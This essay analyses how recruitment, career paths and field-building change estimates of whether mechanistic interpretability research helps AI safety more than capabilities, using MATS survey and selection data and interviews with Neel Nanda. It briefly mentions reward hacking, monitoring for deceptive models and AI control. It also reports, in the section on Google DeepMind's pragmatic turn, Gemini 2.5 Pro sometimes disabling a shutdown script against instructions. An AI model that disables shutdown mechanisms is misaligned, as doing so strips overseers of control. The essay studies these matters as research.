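# How recruitment, careers and field-building change estimates of interpretability's net effect

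## What a net-sign estimate counts and what it leaves out

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A modern language model turns a prompt into an answer by doing simple arithmetic with billions of numbers, called parameters. Engineers do not choose these numbers. An automatic training process adjusts them over an enormous quantity of text until the model predicts that text well, so the people who made the model can read every number without knowing what any of them does. Most machine learning researchers judge a model by its output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to identify the specific computations a network has learned, and most of the argument over the field's net effect concerns this branch. In a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team,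 the host from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours guessed that the field had grown in five years from a handful of people to perhaps hundreds.

Nanda mostly hopes interpretability will improve safety, by helping people test models before release or monitor running models for signs of sabotage or deception. Safety work is research meant mainly to reduce harm from AI systems, including loss of control over them. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant mainly to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. But understanding an AI system tends to help with both kinds of work.

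### One finding, two uses

If a story mentions Harold Pym on its first page and "Harold" appears again on the third, a language model will tend to predict "Pym" as the next word, even if it never saw the name in training. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this behaviour to a small mechanism called the induction head, in which two attention heads work together. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. The earlier head labels each word with the word before it, so "Pym" is labelled "came after Harold". When the model reaches the second "Harold", the later head finds the word with that label, "Pym", and copies it forward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the induction head as the prototypical circuit.

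Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form abruptly during a short period early in training, when the model's ability to learn from its prompt also improves sharply. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted with them. When they disabled the heads in small models, the models lost much of this ability. They acknowledged that their evidence was weaker for large models, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes a continuing debate over how directly the heads contribute.

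Olsson and colleagues thought the abruptness of the change mattered for safety, because reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted, can also appear suddenly in training, and studying one sudden change closely might carry lessons for others. Their research was also used to design new models. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) describes how the H3 paper of December 2022 proposed a language-model design that handles longer texts than the transformer, the standard design, and drew on the induction-head account to work out what such a design had to be able to do. The paper on Hyena, a follow-up design, credited the same research. Understanding how a model retrieves something it read earlier can help researchers monitor that behavior, but it can also help them build more efficient models that do the same thing.

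### The direct account

A net-sign estimate is a judgement of whether a line of research does more good through safety than harm through faster capabilities. In its usual form it covers only direct effects, meaning what the research results themselves do for safety and for capabilities. Written out, that is

$$N_{\text{direct}} = (S_1 - S_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

where $S$ is the amount by which safety techniques lower the risk of catastrophe and $C$ is the amount by which advancing capabilities raise it. The subscript 1 marks the world in which the research happens. The subscript 0 marks the counterfactual, what would have happened without it. Hardly anyone in the debate puts numbers into this, but the subtractions do a lot of work even so.

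A technique that catches deceptive models adds nothing to the safety bracket if a simpler technique would have caught them anyway. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argues roughly this about the whole field, claiming that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours conversation, the interviewer raised a different doubt with Nanda, that companies would pay for the useful parts regardless. Nanda replied that companies would start late and in a hurry, and would use the standard remedy of adding more training examples, which he does not expect to work against deception. If he is right, $S_0$ is lower than it looks and the research deserves more credit.

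The capabilities bracket needs the same treatment, because an insight that a company's engineers would have reached a month later does little harm. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, say that if safety-minded researchers quit the field, commercial researchers might continue the same work less cautiously. They also suspect that the commercial side is already so much larger that the departures would make little difference. In the H3 case, the realised harm also seems to have been slight. Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, commented under the case study that he knew of no capability gain credited to interpretability that had persisted as models grew. He did not find this very reassuring, because so few advances of any kind persist that each case is weak evidence, and a single one that did persist could be very large.

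The formula includes only effects that come through research results. Research also has second-order effects on who works on AI, where they work, and what standing and tools they have. Interpretability draws some people into safety work, and some of those who train in it later leave for capabilities work. AI companies hire interpretability researchers, which affects where those researchers end up and perhaps who else wants to join them. Respectable scientific results can raise the standing of AI safety research among academics and officials who would otherwise ignore it. The field also produces software and teaching material that anyone can use for any purpose.

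These are ordinary considerations. When Wiblin introduced the second part of his 2025 interview with Nanda, he mentioned dozens of influential papers and, in the same sentence, 50 junior researchers Nanda had mentored, seven of them now at major AI companies. The direct account counts the papers but not the mentoring.

### Hobbhahn and Chan on publishing

The fullest attempt to list both benefits and harms is Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023). They wrote for people who already worried about AI risk, and did so partly because H3 had alarmed some of them. Whether to publish is a narrower question than whether to do the research at all, but the benefits and harms are much the same. The sorting in the right-hand column below is not theirs.

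| Effect of publishing, as Hobbhahn and Chan list it | Their verdict | Works mainly through |
|---|---|---|
| Many researchers can coordinate and combine partial approaches | Benefit | Results |
| Newcomers and less connected people can build on the work | Benefit | People |
| Researchers and organisations gain legitimacy | Benefit | Standing |
| Movement-building: outsiders notice the field and take an interest | Benefit | People |
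| Authors take more care and get feedback | Benefit | Results |
| An insight directly makes models more capable | Main harm | Results |
| An insight motivates someone else's capabilities work | Main harm | Results |
| Interpretability tools speed up capabilities work | Main harm | Tools |
| Companies train models against published tests for deception | Minor harm | Results |
| Hype about AI | Minor harm | People |
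| Future models read the research | Minor harm | Results |

Every effect on people or standing in that table is either a benefit or a minor harm. Hobbhahn and Chan give two reasons for ranking hype so low. They think interpretability generates much less of it than other AI work does, and that excitement about interpretability could even pull some researchers out of ordinary capabilities work. They offer no evidence for the second reason, and one critic in the comments pointed out that fascination can also pull people toward capabilities work, giving Hyena as the example. The list also omits people who enter through interpretability, get good at understanding language models, and then take capabilities jobs. It doesn't count what a company gains in recruitment from having a famous interpretability team either, although a commenter mentioned this in passing.

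Movement-building also affects Hobbhahn and Chan's verdict. They say that publication looks robustly positive so long as it does not advance capabilities more than alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). Later, when weighing counterfactuals, they suggest that interpretability may be especially well suited to field-building (deliberate work to enlarge a research field through training, jobs, publications and shared resources), and that this could justify publishing despite some risk. They advise deciding project by project, circulating work with high capabilities potential among a few trusted people and publishing the rest widely.

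Their readers disagreed even about the direct part of the sum, though both sides started from the fact that far fewer people work on interpretability or alignment than on capabilities. One commenter on the post concluded that publishing must be good for relative progress, presumably because a shared result adds proportionally more to a small field than to a big one. Another commenter, under the H3 case study, concluded that the field was "net-bad" because capabilities has so many more people, and easier problems to solve, that any given insight will mostly serve capabilities. A reply to that second argument seems right but limited. If there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, whereas a workable approach to a problem that has none could be very valuable. This does not establish that interpretability supplies such an approach, but it does mean that headcount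 alone cannot determine whether the net effect is positive or negative.

Hobbhahn and Chan also guess that a tool's value for capabilities rises in proportion to its value for alignment. If so, both brackets of the formula grow together as the field progresses, and the difference between them may stay small compared with either one, which is when omitted terms matter most.

### Whether to count indirect effects at all

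Hobbhahn and Chan printed statements from several other researchers, and Nanda's contains the best-known case for setting aside indirect effects. He worries about direct effects on capabilities, such as those from work on induction heads. But he considers worrying about indirect acceleration, whether through field-building or fundamental insights that someone else later builds on, "too hard and paralysing to be worthwhile". He thinks the choice of what to research matters far more than the choice of what to publish. He wants a large and thriving field with serious involvement from academia, accepts that this means including people who are excited about capabilities, and calls "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He is also concerned about newcomers without mentors who are afraid to begin a first project in case it turns out to be dangerous, since such a project is unlikely to produce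 good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough.

This is hard to fault as advice to that newcomer, because nobody can trace one paper's share in the growth of a field, and the hours spent trying are lost to research. But a net-sign estimate covers a whole line of research, and at that level Nanda does count indirect effects. In the same statement he counts a bigger field as a good thing. Commenting on the H3 case a few months later, he called the value of building a thriving academic field "super high", enough to outweigh some help to capabilities, and said it was a win whenever a capabilities researcher moves to interpretability. His own earlier list of reasons to do the research, *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, includes other indirect benefits, such as changes in the culture of machine learning, new norms about checking systems before release, better regulation,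 and evidence that might persuade sceptics to work on the problem. He declines to track the indirect harms, and counting only the benefits biases an estimate toward a positive sign, whatever the true net effect is.

A more consistent position would drop both sides. The standard reply is that leaving the effect out amounts to assigning it a value of zero. *What consequences?* argues that anyone who compares charities by their near effects alone is implicitly assuming that the remaining effects cancel out. Sometimes that assumption is fair. According to a comment under *Five Ways to Handle Flow-Through Effects*, a forum post on the same problem, if you have no idea whether the indirect effects are good or bad, and no way of finding out, their expected value is zero and you may as well ignore them. If there is any evidence that they lean one way, zero is a bad estimate.

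The post itself has a worked example, with invented figures, that shows how much a tilt can do. A malaria charity does 1 unit of good in the short term and 10 in the medium term. In the long run it does either 100 units of good or 100 of harm, depending on whether economic development turns out well for the world, and the donor gives the good outcome a 60% chance, for an expected value of +20. The donor then trusts the medium-term figure a tenth as much as the short-term one, and the long-term figure only half as much as the medium-term one, which gives it a weight of a twentieth:

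$$1 + \tfrac{1}{10}(10) + \tfrac{1}{20}(20) = 3$$

Two thirds of the total comes from effects that a direct-only count would have thrown away, and this is after heavy discounting.

However, the reply also lets people write down whatever number they like. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* observed that reasoning about whether work helps alignment more than capabilities is already fuzzy enough to reach any conclusion, and that researchers will want to conclude that their own work is good. Adding terms for people and prestige gives them more room to do so. This objection is better than Nanda's because it applies to estimates of whole fields. But it is an objection to false precision, which an analyst can avoid by reporting the direct balance as a subtotal and stating what it leaves out.

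The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends something close to this for government regulators who face costs or benefits they cannot measure. He advises them to quantify what they can, acknowledge what they cannot, and then do a break-even analysis, which means working out how large the unmeasured effect would have to be to change the decision. In the malaria example, the total reaches zero when the chance that development turns out well falls to 30%. The donor therefore needs to know only whether that chance could plausibly be under 30%, and can leave open whether it is 55% or 65%.

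In 2023, Nanda thought interpretability had so far had fairly little effect on either capabilities or alignment, mostly because its practitioners were not yet very good at it. If the direct effects on both were close to zero, the break-even point was too, and a modest movement of people in either direction could by itself have determined the sign of the net effect.

Both sides of the estimate now have more to count. On one side, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points to Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, where researchers got further with simple steering (directly adjusting the model's internal activity) than with more complex methods. On the other, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes researchers increasingly using interpretability findings to edit and redesign models as well as to explain them. These additions raise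 the break-even point only if one side has grown more than the other, and nobody has measured whether it has.

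## How interpretability recruits people, and what they would otherwise have done

In 2019 Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later led Anthropic's, had a plan to draw much of machine learning into interpretability. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it that year in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warning that this was his own interpretation of Olah's views. Most machine learning researchers worked by trial and error, making many changes to a model and keeping the ones that raised its benchmark score. Olah wanted them to improve models by first understanding them. He also wanted a large part of the field to stop building models and study what existing ones had learned.

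One way to staff such a field was to convert existing machine learning researchers. Olah thought interpretability would appeal to the many researchers without access to much computing power, because they could still do important work while a few laboratories trained the biggest models. The field was also new enough that impressive results should come easily for a few years, and its work was closer to traditional science, which many people find motivating. The main obstacle was that hiring and promotion depended on conference papers that beat a benchmark. Olah had founded the journal Distill partly to get around this.

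The other way was to train new researchers, and Olah had neuroscientists and systems biologists in mind. Someone who has spent years tracing circuits in animal brains already has a sense of what counts as good evidence about a circuit and which patterns tend to recur. Olah expected such people to find funding, run experiments far more easily than they could on living tissue, and publish new results.

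Hubinger also asked whether all this would speed up capabilities. Olah said it probably would, but he was willing to bet that the good would outweigh the bad. He thought the effect depended on whether people who understand models can design better ones than an automated search can. If they can, capabilities advance faster, but the field also moves toward deliberate design, which Olah expected to help alignment a great deal. If they can't, interpretability has neither effect, but people can still use it to check models for problems.

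That answer concerns research results and leaves out what the recruits would have done otherwise. The plan is ambiguous about whether switching to interpretability takes a researcher out of capabilities work. In the field Olah imagined, many of the researchers who switched would still be making better models, only with more understanding of why the models worked, so their switch shouldn't get full credit for taking someone out of capabilities.

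The mass conversion did not happen, and most machine learning researchers still judge a model by its output. Much of interpretability's growth seems to have come from newcomers like Nanda. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had always heard neural networks were inscrutable and had found this depressing. Then he came across Olah's work on image models, in which single neurons responded to curves or to pictures of Donald Trump.

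### What attracts newcomers

Interpretability is unusually easy to start. A beginner needs some linear algebra, a little probability and a free online programming notebook, but no deep theory of neural networks, since none exists yet. Nanda advised 80,000 Hours listeners to work through some coding tutorials, replicate a paper they liked and then try to extend it, without feeling bad if they dropped the project after two weeks. He has found that newcomers can often produce a paper for a top conference within three or four months if an experienced researcher checks in weekly.

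In a forum thread about why interpretability is so popular, one researcher credited its well-scoped projects and quick feedback, and said that most work on aligning much more capable systems has neither and is miserable to do as a result. Another participant added that interpretability sounds less strange to academics who have not thought much about alignment. Some newcomers may also have later jobs in mind, since the skills are useful well beyond safety.

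By 2023 interpretability was attracting enough people to alarm Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught at safety bootcamps. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* he reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at that June's ARENA, a course in the programming skills needed for safety research, were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research drew 3.12 times as many participants as its hackathons on other topics. He also wrote that every student at the last three bootcamps he had helped with started out interested in interpretability.

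These numbers show what beginners like to try, but not what they go on to do. The person who had run the ARENA course replied in the comments that the final projects were meant to give practice in engineering and teamwork, and that participants had spent much of the course around interpretability researchers. When asked how their views had changed, some participants had become more positive about interpretability and others less, while changes in their views of technical safety research as a whole were more consistently positive. One commenter who strongly disagreed with Segerie's overall case still conceded that, going by his figures, junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

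The best recent comparison comes from MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, 804 reached the final stage, and 126 received offers. At the final stage, applicants chose which mentors' groups, called streams, to apply to, and each stream ranked the applicants it would take. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) sorts 34 of these streams by topic. The three largest categories were interpretability, evaluations of dangerous capabilities (such as whether a model could help with a bioweapon), and AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model works against its operators.

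| Topic | Streams | People who applied to at least one | People ranked by at least one | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 | 6.8% |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 | 8.6% |
| AI control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 | 9.4% |

Interpretability was still the hardest of the three to get into, and nearly as many people applied to its eight streams as to control's 13. About three quarters of the finalists applied to at least one interpretability stream. Slightly more applied to a control stream, and more still to an evaluations stream, so interpretability was far less dominant than it was with 14 projects out of 16. These figures exclude Nanda's stream, which selects people separately and would raise interpretability's share somewhat.

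Other programmes also treat interpretability as one option among several. Anthropic's safety fellowship, which more than 200 people have gone through since early 2025, lists mechanistic interpretability as one of six research areas. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, a guide for applicants to the winter 2027 programme, puts interpretability in a broad "Empirical" track, alongside control. Beginners have more options in 2026 than they had in 2023, and they seem to be taking them.

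The table also suggests that popularity is a poor measure of recruitment. If interpretability's appeal brings one more applicant to MATS, the number of fellows does not change, because the number of mentors limits it. The extra applicant either takes a place that someone else would have had or, much more often, gets rejected. Segerie worried about the rejected applicants, whom he had seen become disappointed and lose motivation. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that mentoring and hiring capacity often limit a subfield's growth more than interest does. This limit loosens over several years as earlier recruits become mentors. In any one year, however, popularity improves a subject's choice of people more than it increases their number.

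### Three kinds of recruit

Suppose that someone does take up interpretability and stays. Without it, this person might have done capabilities work, worked outside AI altogether, or done some other kind of safety work. Let $s$ be the safety value of a year of their interpretability research, $c$ the harm done by a year of capabilities work, and $a$ the value of a year of the other safety work they might have done. If a share $p$ of recruits would otherwise have gone into capabilities and a share $q$ into other safety work, the average gain per recruit is

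$$s + pc - qa$$

Recruiting a would-be capabilities researcher into interpretability adds safety work and avoids the harm their capabilities work would have done. A recruit from outside AI adds only the safety work. A recruit from elsewhere in safety adds the difference in value between their interpretability work and the safety work they would otherwise have done, which is zero if the two are equally valuable and negative if the other work is better.

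In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), MATS estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety is worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. Its reasons were that most capabilities researchers do work of little consequence, such as image generation, and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. This is a guess by an organisation with a stake in the answer, and it covers all of MATS's research areas, not just interpretability. If it is roughly right, $c$ is a tenth to a fifth of $s$, so even if every recruit came from capabilities work, the harm avoided would add only 10 to 20 percent to the value of the safety work itself.

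The last term, the loss of other safety work, can be far bigger. The gain from recruitment disappears if every recruit would have done other safety work as valuable as interpretability, or if about half would have done safety work twice as valuable. On MATS's own figures, how many recruits would have worked on safety anyway, and on what, matters more than whether recruitment keeps people away from capabilities or brings new people into AI. Much of the debate over recruitment has been about those last two concerns. A reader who thinks capabilities work does much more harm than MATS supposes would disagree with this ranking.

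### Would they have worked on AI anyway?

MATS gave its estimate in response to a complaint that programmes like it bring people into AI who would otherwise have stayed out, and so advance capabilities. It replied that most of its fellows would have ended up in machine learning anyway, since the median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. It had also deliberately made itself less attractive than industry. Its grants were well below what the median fellow could earn from an industry internship, though well above academic pay, and applicants had to engage seriously with difficult questions about AI safety. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and through safety forums and job boards.

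The first part is plausible for a doctoral student in machine learning, who was very likely to stay in the field. It is less certain for a physicist, and plenty of machine learning jobs have little to do with making frontier models more capable. The point about advertising does answer the complaint, because people who hear about a fellowship through safety forums are unlikely to be newcomers whom the fellowship drew into AI. But they are also the people most likely to have found other safety work if MATS had turned them down, so the more recruits this defence covers, the more of them belong in $q$.

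MATS has raised its stipend from $5,000 a month for its autumn 2026 programme to $6,400 for winter 2027, with housing, meals and travel on top in both cases. Low pay is therefore a weaker deterrent than it was a few months earlier, unless industry pay rose just as fast. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had come across people at MATS ranging from undergraduates to professors, including mid-career software engineers and quantitative finance researchers. Presumably at least some of them would not otherwise have worked on AI. People can also enter interpretability without going through MATS, because anyone can do the tutorials at home without answering questions about safety.

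Recruitment could do the most harm when it brings in people from outside AI. A neuroscientist who enters AI for interpretability and later moves to capabilities is a capabilities researcher the field would not otherwise have had, whereas a fellow who was always headed for machine learning and makes the same move ends up more or less where they would have been anyway, perhaps with better skills. Olah's second route consists almost entirely of recruits from outside AI. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie suspected that Distill's beautiful articles had already drawn people into machine learning who then went to build models at large laboratories. He gave no evidence for this, and it would be hard to find, since someone drawn in by an article may never have done any interpretability.

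Established academics are a clearer case, as one of them argued in a comment under Hobbhahn and Chan's post on publishing. The academic, who had students at the University of Melbourne moving into the area, observed that the people able to do technical alignment work are largely the same people who do capabilities work. Colleagues in the department were writing many papers for the main machine learning conferences and would publish something whatever happened. The academic thought that speeding up alignment work by several orders of magnitude would require the field to take in whole groups of existing researchers along with their students, as was already beginning to happen in physics and mathematics.

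The academic acknowledged that colleagues who switched would do so because the problems were interesting or brought status, and would drift toward topics that help capabilities as well as safety, but still saw this as progress compared with what they were already doing. That seems right for people with permanent posts, whose alternative is unusually easy to guess. But the gain for each of them may be modest. If they choose topics that serve both purposes, $s$ is smaller than for someone who came to work on safety, and the harm avoided is only part of $c$. The case depends on how many people switch, and on a department being able to switch without waiting for anyone to expand a fellowship.

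### Crowding out other safety work

Segerie's main complaint was about people who had already decided to work on safety. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he granted that interpretability was excellent at recruiting technical people, but said that once recruited, they would probably do better to work on something else unless they had a strong comparative advantage in interpretability. He thought the neglected work included technical research to support regulation, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and training models on inputs designed to make them fail. He offered himself as an example. He had looked for a way to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning, and settled on interpretability without asking many questions. He said he had since steered too many students the same way.

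By 2025, Nanda agreed with much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that interpretability probably attracts more than its share of people, because its puzzles are absorbing and its teaching materials are better than those of newer areas. He was concerned that few people seemed excited about making safe models in the first place, through work such as scalable oversight (supervising models whose work people cannot easily check) and robustness against inputs designed to trick a model. He said that anyone fairly indifferent between subfields should probably choose a more neglected one.

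Nanda also thought that people in AI safety take this reasoning too far by treating researchers as interchangeable. He expected to be much less effective in another field, because he finds interpretability's problems beautiful and depends on quick feedback to stay motivated. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, doubted that many people of 19 or 20 are suited to one area of AI safety but not another. Nanda admitted that he had no experimental data, but his impression was that some very good junior researchers would succeed almost anywhere, while others' strengths would carry over less well.

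The MATS data give this some support. For each topic, MATS tested which of five application scores predicted whether a stream would rank an applicant. In interpretability, the mathematics score mattered most. Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher on it had roughly three times the odds of being ranked, but it made little difference in control or evaluations. Control streams put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. So interpretability mentors often pick people whom control mentors would not have picked.

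They might still have done well at control. In a wider analysis, MATS (2026) found that everything in the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Mentors' preferences during selection are therefore weak evidence of who is suited to which kind of research. The interpretability result also rests on at most 41 successful applicants.

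The 2026 figures are fairly reassuring about whether interpretability leaves too few people for other work. Control streams had 627 applicants and ranked 59 of them. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which Segerie had listed among the neglected work, drew more applicants than interpretability did. MATS counted 373 applicants who listed technical governance among the tracks that interested them, and 20 of these received offers, though some of them may also be in the control and evaluations figures. If one of the 41 had gone for control instead, they would usually have taken a place from another qualified applicant, so the loss to control was the difference between what those two people would have contributed. That is much smaller than the $a$ in the formula, which assumes that the work would have gone undone.

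This applies to places in a programme with far more applicants than mentors. It is less reassuring for problems that have hardly any mentors. Critics often compare interpretability to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. On this view, the hardest parts of alignment attract neither mentors nor applicants. Counting applications to existing streams cannot show whether the critics are right, because nobody can apply to a stream that does not exist.

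### Moving on to other safety work

Another reply to Segerie is that many people start in interpretability and can move to other safety work once they have learned how to do research. For example, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Cody Rushing, whom he had supervised at MATS, now works full-time on control at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Nanda was pleased with the move, and said he sometimes advises people to take other opportunities. Segerie himself left interpretability for what he considered better priorities. He also noted in 2023 that two organisations, Redwood and Conjecture, had partly moved away from it, although new interpretability teams had started elsewhere.

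The largest move on record is by Nanda's team. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced that it had given up its aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead look for problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe, choose the ones its members were best suited to, and use the simplest method that worked. Nanda had told 80,000 Hours in September that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being an enormous success and now saw a high chance of it being a moderately important one.

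One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 on. This technique splits a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can hopefully label. The team kept improving the technique's standard scores without learning whether better scores made it more useful. When the team tried it on practical tasks, it was good for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for. But Nanda said in a talk that month that much simpler methods beat it at detecting or changing something the researchers could already name. The other reason was that models had become more interesting. They now showed behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as acting differently in tests.

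One investigation shows how far from interpretability this can lead. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer and had been warned that it would be shut down if it went on to the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. As Google DeepMind describes it, the researchers first read the reasoning that the model had written out, then changed the instructions to test their guesses, without having to look inside the network. The model turned out to be confused, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. Once the instructions made clear that the shutdown came first, it always complied.

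The team says that work like this is not really mechanistic interpretability, but argues that the skills carry over, especially experience in working with a model's internals and the habit of testing several explanations for puzzling behaviour. If so, Segerie's objection is somewhat weaker, because he compared interpretability with other safety work as though a recruit had to choose one for good. A researcher who learns on circuits and then spends years working out whether models are deceiving people has contributed to both, so the right value for $s$ is an average over the whole career.

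This evidence covers only a few named people and one team, at Google DeepMind, so it doesn't show how often such moves happen. The team is also describing its own decision, and it has access to frontier models and their training data that most researchers lack. Its impression was that the rest of the field had not followed and that most interpretability researchers still preferred basic science driven by curiosity. It expected such work to be over-represented because many of them find it most appealing. The team found it hard to tell whether full reverse-engineering in particular was overcrowded.

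The new work also doesn't address the shortage that worried Nanda most in September, which was of people trying to make models safe in the first place. The team is strongest at auditing and monitoring existing models and explaining their odd behaviour, so moving from circuits to audits does not obviously help with that shortage. Rushing did move to control, one of the areas Nanda had called newer and less well supplied with teaching materials. But a year later MATS had more streams in control than in interpretability, so a judgement about which areas are neglected can go out of date before a newcomer has finished training for one.

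The advice to newcomers has changed accordingly. Google DeepMind tells people who already do interpretability to choose the problem first, and to spend a few days on simple methods before building anything elaborate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda advised people still choosing a subfield to try more than one and apply widely, since most applicants are bad at judging where they fit. He would be sorry if someone who could have done solid work in interpretability aimed only at control and failed to get in.

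He also suggested that people struggling to get into any part of AI safety might learn some interpretability regardless, because they can practise on their own with little computing power and the technical skills are useful elsewhere. Without it, they would do no safety work, at least for the time being. Their choice therefore draws no one away from the neglected areas, and they may eventually move into those areas as researchers.

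## How many interpretability researchers move to capabilities work

Some people recruited into interpretability will later take jobs making models more capable, and will take what they have learned with them. In 2023 MATS described the risk that training programmes might encourage people who end up furthering capabilities as a real and important concern. If many researchers make this move, part of what is counted as a benefit of recruitment should be counted as a harm. But nobody seems to have published a study that follows interpretability researchers through their careers, so any estimate has to rely on records kept for other purposes.

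### Publication records

Such a study could go through authors' papers year by year. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) did this for computer science. It labelled each author as AI, systems or theory based on the papers they published in a given year, and counted a migration whenever the label changed between one active year and the next. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) used a more gradual measure, the distance between an author's mix of topics in one period and the next. Authors in all five subfields it compared mostly kept to similar topics.

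Neither method would transfer easily. Interpretability and capabilities papers both count as AI, so somebody would first have to separate them, and a paper that uses an interpretability finding to redesign a model arguably belongs in both groups. A bigger difficulty is that people in capabilities jobs may stop publishing. Someone who joins a company to train its next model may never write a paper about it, and the first method doesn't count a year without papers as active, so this person would drop out of the data without being counted as having moved. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) used publication data to track AI researchers from universities into companies, which is an easier task because papers usually list an author's employer but not what else the author does there.

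Safety fellowships are a better source, because they can ask their alumni what they do now, whether or not those alumni still publish. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on how the term "mechanistic interpretability" came into wide use, describes MATS as a key route into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. But fellowships cover every safety topic. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that interpretability made up about 26% of the programme at the time.

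According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), papers on interpretability and on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. An estimate of how many safety researchers move to capabilities work therefore mostly describes people who work on other topics. If a quarter of a programme's fellows do interpretability and 4% of all its fellows move to capabilities work, the rate among the interpretability fellows could be anywhere from zero to 16%.

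### The 2024 MATS survey

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. The percentages below are from MATS, except the last, which is the remainder. The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages.

| Current work | Share of respondents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on alignment or control | 49% | 35 |
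| Doing alignment research independently | 29% | 21 |
| Working or interning on capabilities | 1.4% | 1 |
| Anything else | about 21% | 15 |

The first two rows add up to the 78% that MATS reports as working on alignment. The last row probably includes people like the postdoc who told MATS that their job was unrelated to alignment, though they still thought about it in their spare time.

The 1.4% in capabilities is one person. MATS's report originally listed five alumni who had chosen "working/interning on AI capabilities" as their current work, but an erratum removed two who had not completed the programme in the period the survey covered. Of the remaining three, one described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and another as "Pretraining team at Anthropic". Pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, is about as central to capabilities as a job can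 be. The third worked at an incubator on startups meant to improve AI safety.

Two of these three first answered the survey in September 2024, too late for the statistics, but MATS included their descriptions for transparency. Adding them makes 3 people out of 74, or 4%. This is probably a little too high as a share of everyone who answered, because the erratum mentions late respondents only if they chose capabilities, and any others would increase the total. The person at the incubator also doesn't sound much like a capabilities researcher. MATS doesn't say which of the three was in the original 72, so the published 1.4% may refer to someone helping safety startups and leave out both people in pretraining.

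MATS also doesn't give the three alumni's research topics, so they may have gone into pretraining from interpretability or from some other part of safety.

### The alumni who did not answer

If 72 people were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all, and about 85 of them did not answer. Let $r$ be the share of those 85 who were working on capabilities. The share among all alumni is then

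$$\frac{1 + 85r}{157}$$

If non-respondents worked in capabilities at the same rate as respondents, the overall share would still be 1.4%. If 20% of non-respondents worked in capabilities, that would add 17 people, bringing the total to 18 out of 157, or about 11%. If 10% did, the overall share would be about 6%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the share of non-respondents in capabilities work, which MATS did not observe.

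There is some reason to think $r$ was higher than 1.4%. Someone who has left for a pretraining team has less reason to fill in a form for an AI safety programme, and might find it awkward. Two of the three people who chose capabilities answered months after the others, and people who answer late may resemble people who never answer. But it is hard to tell how strong this evidence is without knowing how many other alumni answered late. Plenty of people also ignore surveys because they are busy, some of them with safety research.

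A rate of 20% might still seem high. In its announcement for the summer 2026 programme, MATS gave a broader count, saying that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, out of 446 fellows over four years. If the early cohorts were similar, about 20% of them were doing something else, and an 11% share in capabilities would be more than half of that group. Among the people who answered in 2024, at most one in 16 of those outside alignment work was in capabilities. The non-respondents could have been very different, but for the share to reach 11%, those who weren't in safety work would have had to be in capabilities far more often than their counterparts who responded.

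Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of the 446 alumni had gone on to get permanent jobs in AI safety, including some independent researchers living on grants. Someone who took a safety job and then left it for a pretraining team would count toward the 80% under Kidd's wording but not under the announcement's. He also thought that about 98% of alumni were employed in some capacity, which leaves about 18%, or 80 people, in jobs outside safety. At most that many work in capabilities, provided MATS has classified the other 80% correctly. Neither the announcement nor the interview gave a figure for capabilities or said how many alumni MATS had heard from.

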